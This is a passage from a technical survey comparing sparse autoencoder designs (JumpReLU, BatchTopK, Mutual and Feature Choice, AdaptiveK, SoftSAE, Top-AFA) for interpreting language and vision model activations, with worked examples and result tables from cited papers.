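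This function is called JumpReLU. In the two-dimensional example, input A has pre-activations 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and only the last belongs to a real feature. A ReLU with the same detectors needs a bias of $-2.4$ or lower to set the other two to zero, which cuts the real feature from 3.0 to at most 0.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 also sets them to zero but leaves the real feature at 3.0. On input B, with pre-activations 3.0, 2.0 and 3.4, the same threshold passes the right number of latents, two, but the wrong pair.

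Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly with the L0 penalty:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

On a single input, a slightly higher threshold nearly always changes nothing. Over many inputs, it turns the latent off on a few of them, so the average loss does change smoothly. Its derivative is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_j\, d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; p_j = \theta_j\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, f_j(\theta_j),$$

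where $f_j$ is the probability density of the pre-activation. The expectation is the increase in squared error from turning the latent off on inputs where it is right at its threshold, and $\lambda$ is the saving. For a single feature with the correct direction, the expectation equals $\theta_j^2$ (the formula counts a latent exactly at its threshold as half active). The threshold therefore moves towards $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the value from the one-variable calculation.

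Training estimates this derivative from a batch using a straight-through estimator, which keeps the jump when computing the output but substitutes an invented slope when computing gradients. Only pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold contribute to the estimate. Each one pushes the threshold down if the latent reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ on that input, and up if it doesn't. A window that is too narrow contains few examples and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes inputs that provide little information about the threshold. All the other weights get no gradient from the penalty and learn only from the reconstruction error, as they do in TopK, so the penalty doesn't shrink the coefficients.

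As with the L1 penalty, a researcher has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) counts as a major drawback of JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried a remedy, which replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

for a target count $T$. Their trained autoencoders ended up close to their targets. But if the formula applies to each input separately, as they write it, it also penalises variation. With $T = 30$, counts of 10 and 50 each cost $0.44\lambda$, although their average is exactly on target, and a count of 30 on both inputs costs nothing. A designer who wants the count to follow the input should apply the formula to the average over a batch.

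Training can also miss the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds noise to the pre-activations, and its JumpReLU autoencoders with a target of 256 active latents had 122 and 203 at the two highest noise levels. The TopK autoencoders kept their count because their design fixes it.

### Later comparisons

In 2024, researchers mainly judged autoencoders by how little they damaged the language model's predictions at a given average number of active latents. On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. Human raters and an automated test found the latents of all three about equally interpretable. These results now need some caution. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the benchmark suite SAEBench found in 2025 that a better trade-off between sparsity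 and reconstruction doesn't reliably improve concept detection or automated interpretability scores.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, treat JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the two state-of-the-art designs. BatchTopK shares a budget across a batch and switches to one threshold for all latents after training. They trained both designs on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B and tested how well classifiers performed using only 16 latents. The two did about equally well at low average counts of active latents, but JumpReLU did much better at high ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, and an average count can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In their synthetic data, JumpReLU also tended to settle near the true average count.

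The old L1 design does best on a different test. Delisle and Tan trained each design several times from different random starts and picked the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions. They then measured the share of these latents with a close match in another run, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7.

| Model | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
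| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Delisle and Tan trace the low numbers to massive activations, which are extremely large values on a few tokens. These cause a single direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this component equally well in many ways. For example, the vector $(1.2, 0)$ is 1.2 times the direction $(1, 0)$, but it is also the sum of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. If TopK allows two active latents, both reconstructions are exact, and different runs learn different ones. The L1 penalty is 1.2 for the first and 2 for the second, so it favours the single aligned latent.

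They confirmed this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, which raised the share of matched latents from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed the reconstruction error. The Gated design does not penalise the final coefficients, and also penalising them on GPT-2 raised its share of matched latents from 11% to 98%. So the pressure on magnitudes that causes shrinkage also helps make the solution consistent between runs. The JumpReLU results may not apply to every version of JumpReLU, because Delisle and Tan used scheduled thresholds. An L0 penalty would also favour using one latent over two.

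A consistent solution isn't necessarily a correct one. On input B, basis pursuit would return the same wrong pair every time.

### Inputs that differ in scale

A threshold adapts to the number of features but is sensitive to their size. Suppose one activation contains 10 orthogonal features of size 1, and a second is the first multiplied by 0.25, so it contains the same 10 features at size 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all 10 features in the first activation and none in the second. TopK with $k = 10$ keeps the right 10 in both, assuming the encoder has no biases, because multiplying an activation by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of its features.

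The L1 penalty has the same weakness. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it keeps all 10 features on both inputs, but shrinks each feature by 10% on the first input and 40% on the second.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 solves the problem only if the features are orthogonal. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, as in the earlier estimates, interference from the 10 features of size 1 would push about 20 absent features above 0.2. Separate thresholds for each latent don't help either, because the same features are strong on one input and weak on the other. Separate thresholds are useful when one feature is typically stronger than another.

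One possible fix is to rescale every activation to the same length before encoding, as RMSNorm does, and undo the rescaling afterwards. The table adds a third input with 50 orthogonal features of size 1. Its last column shows the results after rescaling each activation to $\sqrt{10}$, the length of the first input.

| Input | Threshold of 0.5 | TopK with $k = 10$ | Threshold of 0.5 after rescaling |
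| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 features of size 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 features of size 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 features of size 1 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Rescaling makes the first two inputs identical, but it shrinks the features of the third to 0.45, just below the threshold. A threshold of 0.4 would give the right answer on all three inputs but would fail on an input with more than 62 equal features. One very strong feature can also push weaker ones below the threshold. If an input has one feature of size 10 and ten of size 1, rescaling reduces the ten smaller features to 0.30, which is below even a threshold of 0.4.

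Many papers normalise activations in a weaker way that doesn't address this problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. This makes it easier to reuse training settings on other models, but an activation four times as long as another stays four times as long.

Activation lengths vary a great deal in some models. Delisle and Tan removed unusually long activations from the data for Qwen Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, using cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cut-off removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so nearly all the outliers are more than 20 times the median length. Since $0.008 \times 20^2 = 3.2$, these few tokens would contribute most of the average squared length, and dividing by a single constant would mainly adjust for them.

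TopK doesn't handle such tokens well either. On tokens with massive activations in three models, including GPT-2, a TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$ used about 63 of its active latents for directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before encoding and added it back afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the error in the rest of the activation by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

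Rescaling each input corrects the measurement of reconstruction. The TopK autoencoders that Gao and colleagues released for GPT-2 use activations centred and rescaled separately for each token. For one of these autoencoders, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the rescaled units.

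### Adding a penalty before TopK

TopK is unaffected by scale and the penalties let the number of active latents vary, so combining them is natural. Jacquier and colleagues add a sparsity penalty to the activations just before the TopK step. If the penalty pushes enough of them to zero, fewer than $k$ latents remain active and $k$ is only a maximum.

For input $i$ in a batch of $N$, let $r^{(i)}$ be the pre-activations after a ReLU and $z^{(i)}$ the coefficients that TopK keeps. The first penalty applies only to what TopK discards:

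$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \mu \odot (r^{(i)} - z^{(i)}) \big\rVert_1.$$

The second uses the effective number of active units, or rather its square root:

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert \mu \odot r^{(i)} \rVert_1}{\lVert \mu \odot r^{(i)} \rVert_2}.$$

The mask $\mu$ is 1 for latents that TopK selects at least once in the batch and 0 for the others. Unselected latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would only push them towards never activating. In one test on CLIP, removing the mask raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

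Only the ratio penalty $R_2$ pushes directly for fewer than $k$ active latents. On input A with $k = 2$, TopK keeps the values 3.0 and 2.4, and $R_1$ penalises only the 1.8, so the surplus latent stays. The gradient of $R_2$ lowers every value below

$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert_2^2}{\lVert r \rVert_1}$$

and raises every value above it. On input A this level is 2.5, so the penalty lowers both false latents and raises the true one. Multiplying the activation by 0.25 multiplies the level by 0.25 too, so the penalty avoids the scale problem of a fixed threshold. It doesn't correct a wrong ranking, however. On input B the level is 2.92, and the penalty lowers the true feature $d_2$ and strengthens the wrong pair.

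Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on three vision models: CLIP, a similar image-text model called SigLIP2, and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They used two image datasets and budgets of 32, 64 and 128. Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. These are the averages for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at $k = 32$:

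| Vision model | TopK | With $R_1$ | With $R_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Labelled-image transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

The gains are large for the labelled-image transformer and small for SigLIP2. A separate measure based on image labels shows a similar pattern. Reconstruction was about as good as without a penalty or slightly better, partly because the penalty strength for each setting was chosen to give the highest monosemanticity among those that didn't worsen reconstruction on validation data.

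The two penalties also behave differently when $k$ changes after training. If the autoencoder keeps more latents than it did in training, the error rises in plain TopK but stays nearly flat with either penalty. If it keeps fewer, only $R_2$ reduces the error relative to plain TopK, and its advantage grows as $k$ falls. This is because $R_2$ concentrates the activation in the first few latents, whereas $R_1$ hardly changes the latents that TopK keeps. Simple classifiers trained on the CLIP latents show the same pattern. All versions reach an accuracy of about 82% with enough latents, but the $R_2$ version needs far fewer.

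Jacquier and colleagues don't report active counts for individual inputs, so it is unclear how often $k$ really acts as a cap. Delisle and Tan's experiment on GPT-2 offers a hint, although the L1 penalty they added to TopK acts on the coefficients that TopK keeps. At the strongest penalty setting, the average number of active features fell only from 64.00 to 63.47.

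## A budget shared across many inputs

Like TopK, BatchTopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, but as an average per input. It multiplies this average by the number of inputs in a training batch and keeps that many of the batch's largest activations, so the number of active features can vary between inputs, as it does in penalty-based designs.

### Pooling the pre-activations

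For a batch of $N$ inputs and an average budget of $k$, each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the pre-activation of every latent on every input.
2. The rule pools all these numbers and keeps the $kN$ largest, whichever inputs they come from.
3. It sets the rest to zero, and the decoder rebuilds each input from the latents that it has left.

*VFUSE* (2026), which uses BatchTopK to study a protein model, expresses the rule as a cutoff at the $kN$-th largest pre-activation. All inputs in a batch share this cutoff, which changes from batch to batch.

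If a batch consists of inputs A and B from the two-dimensional example and the average budget is 1.5 per input, the rule keeps the three largest of the six pre-activations, shown in bold.

| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 1.8 | 2.4 | **3.0** |
| Input B | **3.0** | 2.0 | **3.4** |

Input A gets one latent and input B gets two, the right number for each. TopK would need $k = 1$ for A and $k = 2$ for B. Input B still gets the wrong two latents, because pooling doesn't change the ranking within an input.

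In the earlier example, where inputs had 10 or 50 equally strong features equally often, TopK with $k = 30$ lost a third of the energy. Sharing the budget between two inputs halves this loss to a sixth, because the features exceed the budget only when both inputs have 50, which happens a quarter of the time. With 4,096 inputs, the loss is about 0.4%. The number of features per input has a standard deviation of 20, but the standard deviation of the average over 4,096 inputs is only 0.3, so the total number of features is almost always close to the budget.

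*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference with Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each additional active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, one more latent would lower the error by 1 on an input with 50 features but would not lower it on an input with 10. Moving a latent from the input with 10 features to the one with 50 therefore reduces the total error, and BatchTopK makes all such moves at once.

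### From a batch rule to one threshold

Awkwardly, pooling makes an input's code depend on the rest of its batch. Suppose input A shares a batch with an input whose pre-activations are 6.0, 4.0 and 6.8, twice those of input B. All three places in the shared budget go to the stronger input, so input A has no active latents.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by replacing the rule after training with one fixed threshold. They take the smallest positive value that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

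$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{z_j^{(i)} : z_j^{(i)} > 0\}\big].$$

A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation reaches $\theta$, regardless of what else is in the batch. This is a JumpReLU encoder with the same threshold for every latent. Their earlier blog post, *BatchTopK: A Simple Improvement for TopK-SAEs* (2024), gives another reason for the change. Training batches mix tokens from many texts, but a batch used after training may come from a single text with closely related features.

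The threshold slightly improved the results in the blog post, likely because the batch cutoff is a noisy version of the same threshold, according to the post. Swapping the rules after training worked poorly in both directions, so the benefit seems to come from training with the pooled rule. But variance explained fell by less than 0.01 when Balagansky and colleagues gave a TopK autoencoder a threshold, so the damage from swapping probably depends on the setup.

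Other implementations estimate the threshold during training. The Kempner Institute's documentation for its Overcomplete library describes an estimate with a momentum setting, such as 0.95. If this is the usual running average, the newest batch would have a weight of 5%. The library also defines its budget for the entire batch, so a user who wants 50 active latents per input must multiply 50 by the batch size.

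One can also give each latent its own threshold after training. *MetaSAEs* (2026) did this because it counted how often pairs of latents are active together, and under BatchTopK those counts would have depended on how the tokens were batched. It used 5 million tokens to find the threshold at which each latent is active as often as under BatchTopK. With large, well-mixed batches, these thresholds should all be close to the global one, because the cutoff varies little from batch to batch.

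Training adjusts JumpReLU's separate thresholds, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that no gradient reaches the BatchTopK threshold, which changes only when the encoder does. On Gemma-2 2B, they found that the BatchTopK threshold was much higher than the JumpReLU thresholds and, as one would expect, fell as the average number of active features rose. The JumpReLU thresholds became more spread out and rose, perhaps to offset a rise in the encoder's biases.

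### The 2024 comparison

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text in batches of 4,096. The GPT-2 dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384. The budgets for BatchTopK and TopK were 16, 32 and 64. For JumpReLU, they chose three penalty strengths for each model to get similar average numbers of active latents.

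BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and did less damage to the models' predictions, with few exceptions. On GPT-2 Small, it also did better than JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every budget, but did less damage to predictions only at the smallest budget, $k = 16$.

The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active latents were the markers that open each text. Each text was 128 tokens long, so these markers made up about one token in 128. According to the blog post, the first results came from a single sweep and could be a fluke. The later paper did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

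BatchTopK has since become a common baseline, but papers set very different budgets for it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses an average of 20 active latents per input, with a dictionary of 16,384. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses targets of 400, 600 and 800 with dictionaries of about the same size.

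### When the count misses its target

During training, the average number of active features per input is exactly $k$. Once a threshold replaces the batch rule, the average is no longer fixed at $k$. *SoftSAE* reports the target and achieved counts for autoencoders trained on CLIP image embeddings and on Gemma-2-2B. The table also gives the variance explained by BatchTopK and TopK with the same target.

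| Activations | Target | BatchTopK count | Drift | BatchTopK | TopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 60 | 61.9 | +3% | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| CLIP | 140 | 152.8 | +9% | 0.943 | 0.933 |
| CLIP | 220 | 235.2 | +7% | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 19.5 | −3% | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 75.6 | −5% | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 320 | 302.3 | −6% | 0.928 | 0.927 |

The drift distorts comparisons between the two designs at the same target. At a target of 140 on CLIP, BatchTopK appears to explain 0.010 more of the variance than TopK, but it uses 152.8 latents. Interpolating between the TopK results suggests that TopK would explain about 0.941 with that many, which reduces the advantage to 0.002. On Gemma-2-2B the two designs tie at a target of 80, but BatchTopK uses about four fewer latents. Adjusting for that gives it a similarly small but real advantage of roughly 0.002.

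*SoftSAE* doesn't explain the drift, but its CLIP results suggest a possible cause. The autoencoders were trained on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and evaluated on ImageNet. If ImageNet images produce more pre-activations above the threshold, the count rises. The paper's own design, which predicts the number of active latents for each image instead of using a global threshold, also overshot on CLIP, with 149.3 active latents for a target of 140. A difference between the two image collections would explain both results, and counts on unseen CC3M images could test this.

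The shortfall on Gemma-2-2B is harder to explain. The paper's design also falls short, averaging 74.4 active features against a target of 80, but its training penalty favors using less than the full budget. A poor estimate of the threshold is another possible cause. Random variation between batches is probably too small to produce a drift of 5%, since in the example with 10 or 50 features it changes the average count in a batch of 4,096 by only about 1%. A running estimate could also lag behind the encoder if the weights are still changing.

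A researcher who needs an exact average can restore it by recalibrating the threshold on the new data. The blog post suggests using a quantile. For a target of 140 active latents out of 4,096, this is the value that 3.4% of all pre-activations exceed. But if ImageNet images really do contain more features than CC3M images, the higher count is correct, and recalibrating would remove features to meet the target.

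### Dividing a fixed number of matches

Ayonrinde developed almost the same rule at about the same time and called it Mutual Choice. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* treats the choice of active latents as a resource allocation problem. The pre-activations form a table with one row per input and one column per latent. A cell that stays active is a match, and the whole table may contain at most $M$ matches.

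TopK limits each input to $k$ active latents. Feature Choice limits how many inputs in the batch each latent can be active on. Mutual Choice, like BatchTopK, limits only the total number of activations across the batch. The names come from mixture-of-experts models, in which either tokens choose which parts of the network process them or those parts choose which tokens to process.

To see the difference, add input C, the activation $(2, 0)$, to the earlier batch. It contains only feature 1, with strength 2, and its pre-activations are 2.0, 0 and 1.2. With three matches to distribute, the rules give:

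| Rule | Input A | Input B | Input C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, one per row | $d_3$ | $d_3$ | $d_1$ |
| Feature Choice, one per column | $d_2$ | $d_1, d_3$ | none |
| Mutual Choice, three in total | $d_3$ | $d_1, d_3$ | none |

Feature Choice assigns the single slot for $d_3$ to input B, which doesn't contain that feature, so input A gets only $d_2$. TopK is the only rule here that guarantees every input at least one active latent.

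### Whether the largest values matter most

All three rules rely on the assumption that a larger pre-activation contributes more to the reconstruction, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. As with TopK, this holds exactly when the directions are orthogonal and of length one and the detectors match them. Keeping the largest $M$ values in the table then gives the smallest possible total error.

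Fixing the length of the dictionary directions matters even more with a shared budget than with a penalty. Latents compete across the whole batch, so one with a shorter direction and larger values would be selected more often without contributing more to the reconstruction.

The assumption that the largest values matter most can fail when latent directions overlap. In a batch of inputs A and C with two active latents to distribute, the two largest values are 3.0 and 2.4, both from A, so A gets both latents and C gets none. A then has an error of 5.76, the same as under TopK with $k = 2$, and C has an error of 4, its entire squared length. One latent for each input would give a total error of zero. TopK also assumes that large values matter most, but with $k = 1$ it gives each input one latent, so A could not have taken C's.

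Such marginal choices are common. Gao and colleagues noted in an online discussion of their work that the value just below the TopK cutoff is almost always substantially positive. A method that pools the budget therefore has to select from many plausible candidates.

JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders need only a weaker version of the assumption, because each latent has its own threshold and those with naturally small values don't have to compete with those that have large ones. Ayonrinde also concedes that a weak activation could be critically important in a certain context. For instance, it might strongly affect the language model's prediction while adding very little to the length of the activation vector. Any rule that favours large values would tend to miss it.

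### Limits on how often each latent is active

Feature Choice has to decide how many inputs each latent may take. The simplest option is the same number for all, but real latents differ enormously in how often they are active. When Ayonrinde ranked the latents of autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues by frequency, a Zipf curve fitted the frequencies well, with an $R^2$ of 0.982. Word frequencies follow a similar curve, in which the frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to the rank. The limit for the latent of rank $i$ is therefore

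$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}},$$

with $\alpha$ fixed at 1 and $\beta$ around 6.8 for GPT-2.

In the paper's experiments, a batch contains 1,536 tokens and 0.8% of latents are active. For a dictionary of 6,144 latents, that makes about 75,500 matches per batch, which the formula divides as follows:

| Rank of the latent | Tokens under the Zipf limit | Tokens under a uniform limit |
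| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,437 | 12 |
| 100 | 105 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 12 |
| 6,144 | 2 | 12 |

A uniform limit would be far too strict for latents that are active on many tokens. Gao and colleagues found one for text position that was active on 40% of tokens, which would be 614 tokens in a batch of this size. Zipf limits beat uniform ones by more than 10% in loss recovered, which compares using a reconstruction with setting the activation to zero.

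Ayonrinde takes this as evidence that natural features are not equally common. That seems right, but the result doesn't establish that true features follow a Zipf curve, because the comparison was only with uniform limits. The curve also came from autoencoders trained with TopK. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to be active early in training receive more updates, become more useful and are then active even more often. If so, training produces part of the curve.

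The paper also uses the curve to identify "dying" latents, which are among the least frequent 25% and less than 60% as frequent as the curve predicts. An additional loss trains these latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the others miss. The main procedure trains with Mutual Choice, this loss, and a similar loss for dead latents, then optionally fine-tunes with Feature Choice and no additional losses.

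On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, both designs recovered more of the loss than TopK at the same average count, and Feature Choice left no dead latents. However, both designs changed the loss as well as the allocation rule, and Feature Choice added an extra phase of training. The runs were also short, at about 15 million tokens each (10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens), compared with a billion in the BatchTopK experiments.

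| Design | Dead latents, about 6,000 in total | Dead latents, millions in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 9.0% | over 90% of 16 million |
| ReLU with L1 and resampling | 5.1% | 64.7% of 34 million |
| TopK | 0% | 7% of 16 million |
| Feature Choice | 0% | 0% of 16 or 34 million |

At the smaller size, TopK has no dead latents either. The larger figures for the other designs come from other laboratories' work on much larger language models, so the comparison isn't controlled. Feature Choice has no dead latents largely because of how it is defined. It requires every latent to be active on some tokens in each batch, whether or not the batch contains that latent's feature. A latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would still be active on about two of every 1,536 tokens, and nearly all of those activations would be false.

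Large dictionaries need very large batches for this to work. Matching each of 34 million latents to one of 1,536 tokens would require about 22,000 active latents per token. With 100 active latents per token, the batch would need 340,000 tokens. Ayonrinde recommends batches large enough for each latent to be active every few batches. This reduces forced activations of rare features but does not eliminate them.

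### Strong inputs and strong features

A more basic objection is that a pooled rule gives an input more active features when its values are larger, though their size may have little to do with how many features the input contains. *SoftSAE* calls the resulting variation "largely incidental" and argues that several high activations may reflect redundancy or noise. Input A is an example of redundancy because its three pre-activations are all high but it has only one feature.

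Rescaling each input to length one first removes part of the problem. Input A lost all its latents when it shared a batch with an input twice as strong as input B. After rescaling, input A has pre-activations of 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, and input B has 0.83, 0.55 and 0.94, however strong it was originally. The three largest are then one from input A and two from input B, as before. The blog post and Ayonrinde both normalise their inputs this way.

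But rescaling weakens each feature of an input that has many, so a tight budget favours inputs with few features. If an input with 10 equal orthogonal features and one with 50 share 40 places, the first keeps all 10 and the second loses 20. This minimises the squared error, because each lost feature accounts for only 2% of the second input's energy, but it puts all the errors in the support on the input with more features.

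A large component shared by all activations can also dominate the selection. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that TopK then selects almost the same $k$ latents on every input, those that best match the shared component. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, 99.2% would never be active. A pooled rule would also select almost the same latents every time, so the number of active latents per input would hardly vary. Subtracting the average activation before encoding removes this component.

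Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare features with very large values crowd out weaker but more informative ones. Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, scores each latent across the whole batch, keeps a pool of the $k\ell$ best-scoring latents, and applies BatchTopK within that pool. A small $\ell$ makes the pool very selective, while a large enough $\ell$ gives ordinary BatchTopK.

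These autoencoders were trained on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, using 25 million tokens. With $\ell$ between 3 and 5, autoencoders using the best scoring rules detected known concepts more accurately than BatchTopK. They also showed less absorption, in which a general latent stays off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. BatchTopK still had the best reconstruction, and no single pool size was best on every measure.

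These gains probably do not come from excluding rare, strong features. One of the two best scores is the Euclidean norm of a latent's values over the batch. This norm ranks a latent with value 100 on 5% of the inputs above one with value 10 on half of them, because their root mean squares are 22.4 and 7.1. Oozeer and colleagues give the opposite ranking for this example. The other score is the square of the same norm plus a constant, so it ranks latents identically. Both scores mainly exclude latents that contribute little energy to the batch.

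The lottery was more likely to appear in their synthetic data, which had 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. These included rare strong features, active on 2% of inputs, and weak features a fifth as strong, active on 20%. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance. The Sampled-SAEs did substantially worse, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. They had not yet measured how many of the true features each design recovered, so the experiment doesn't show whether BatchTopK missed the weak ones.

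## Choosing a number for each input

A shared budget lets the active count vary, but the rule doesn't estimate how many features each input contains. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 set a separate count for each input, based on a rating of the text's complexity, the reconstruction error, the length of the activation vector or the spread of the latents' scores.

### A rating of the text

AdaptiveK, the design of Yao and colleagues, gives more latents to texts that look more complex. The language model GPT-4.1-mini rates each text from 0 to 10. The rating is a weighted average of six scores: 25% for conceptual density, 20% each for vocabulary and syntax, 15% for specialised knowledge, and 10% each for reasoning and reliance on outside context. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, then learns to predict the rating $c$ from the activation. An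 S-shaped function turns the prediction into a budget:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + \exp\!\left(-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)}.$$

With the default values $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and $s = 6$, a text rated 0 gets 34 latents, one rated 5 gets 170 and one rated 10 gets 306. An appendix gives the steepness $s$ as 0.6, but that would put every budget between 148 and 192, while the paper's examples range from 95 to 298. Near the middle of the scale, a one-point change in rating changes the budget by about 45 latents, so the probe's root mean squared error of 1.23 points on Gemma-2 2B corresponds to about 55 latents.

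Training has three phases:

1. Ridge regression fits the probe to the ratings of 250,000 texts, using only the activation at the last token of each.
2. The autoencoder trains on the same activations while the probe stays frozen. Its loss is the squared error, a small L1 penalty divided by the activation's length, and a term that revives dead latents.
3. For the last 10% of the steps, the autoencoder and the probe train together. The loss now also includes the probe's prediction error and a penalty on moving the probe away from its first-phase weights.

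Yao and colleagues added the last penalty to keep the reconstruction objective from corrupting the probe, but the formulas as written leave almost no way for that to happen. A TopK step gives the same output with a budget of 187.2 as with 187.3, so no gradient from the reconstruction reaches the budget. Unless the code contains a substitute gradient, AdaptiveK gives extra latents to inputs that GPT-4.1-mini would rate as complex, without being trained on whether those latents help.

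The average count also can't be set directly. It was 214 on the Gemma-2 2B test texts, and changing it requires training again with a different $k_{\min}$ or $k_{\max}$.

### A count learned from the error

*SoftSAE* drops the ratings and trains a small network to predict the count:

$$\hat{k} = \sigma(\text{MLP}(x)) \cdot k_{\max}.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the network's output to between 0 and 1, and $k_{\max}$ is twice the target average. This cap could matter for very uneven data. If 90% of inputs have 10 features and 10% have 50, the average is 14, and no input can get more than 28 latents. The network has one hidden layer, which is as wide as the dictionary and starts from a copy of the encoder's weights. The network therefore has about as many weights as the encoder and makes the whole autoencoder about 50% larger.

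To let the reconstruction error train this network, SoftSAE replaces TopK during training with a soft version that multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to $\hat{k}$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. For example, input A has pre-activations of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 for $d_3$, $d_2$ and $d_1$. If $\hat{k} = 1.5$, an S-shaped curve centred on 2.4 could give weights of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. Raising $\hat{k}$ slightly would mostly raise the weight of $d_2$, which input A doesn't contain. That would increase the error, so gradient descent lowers $\hat{k}$ for inputs like this one.

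A latent with a tiny soft weight can still pass information to the decoder while using little of the budget. Training on Gemma-2 2B therefore freezes the network, rounds its predictions and applies ordinary TopK for the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps.

A penalty keeps the average predicted count $\bar{k}$ near the target $k$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta(\bar{k} - k)}\right).$$

The penalty depends only on the average count, so counts of 10 and 50 give the same penalty as two counts of 30. It is close to zero below the target and rises steadily above it. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 5$, the slope one latent below the target is under 1% of the full slope, so the penalty probably explains little of the shortfall in SoftSAE's counts on Gemma-2 2B.

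### Accounting for the activation's length

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use a signal that needs no extra training. If the dictionary directions are orthogonal, the squared length of a sum equals the sum of its terms' squared lengths. The right latents should then have the same total energy as the activation. Their rule, Top-AFA, sorts the latents by the size of their contribution $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ and picks the $k$ that minimises

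$$\left|\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(z_j \lVert d_j \rVert\big)^2} - \lVert x - b \rVert_2\right|.$$

This avoids the scale problem of thresholds, since multiplying an activation by a constant scales both terms equally. With orthogonal features, Top-AFA finds the right count for 10 features of size 1, for 10 of size 0.25 and for 50 of size 1.

When directions overlap, the squared pre-activations of an input's features may not sum to the activation's squared length. The rule still works on input A, because the largest pre-activation, 3.0, equals the activation's length. Input B has length 3.61, and its largest pre-activation is 3.4. Adding the next one, 3.0, would raise the combined length to 4.53, so the rule stops at one latent although the input has two features.

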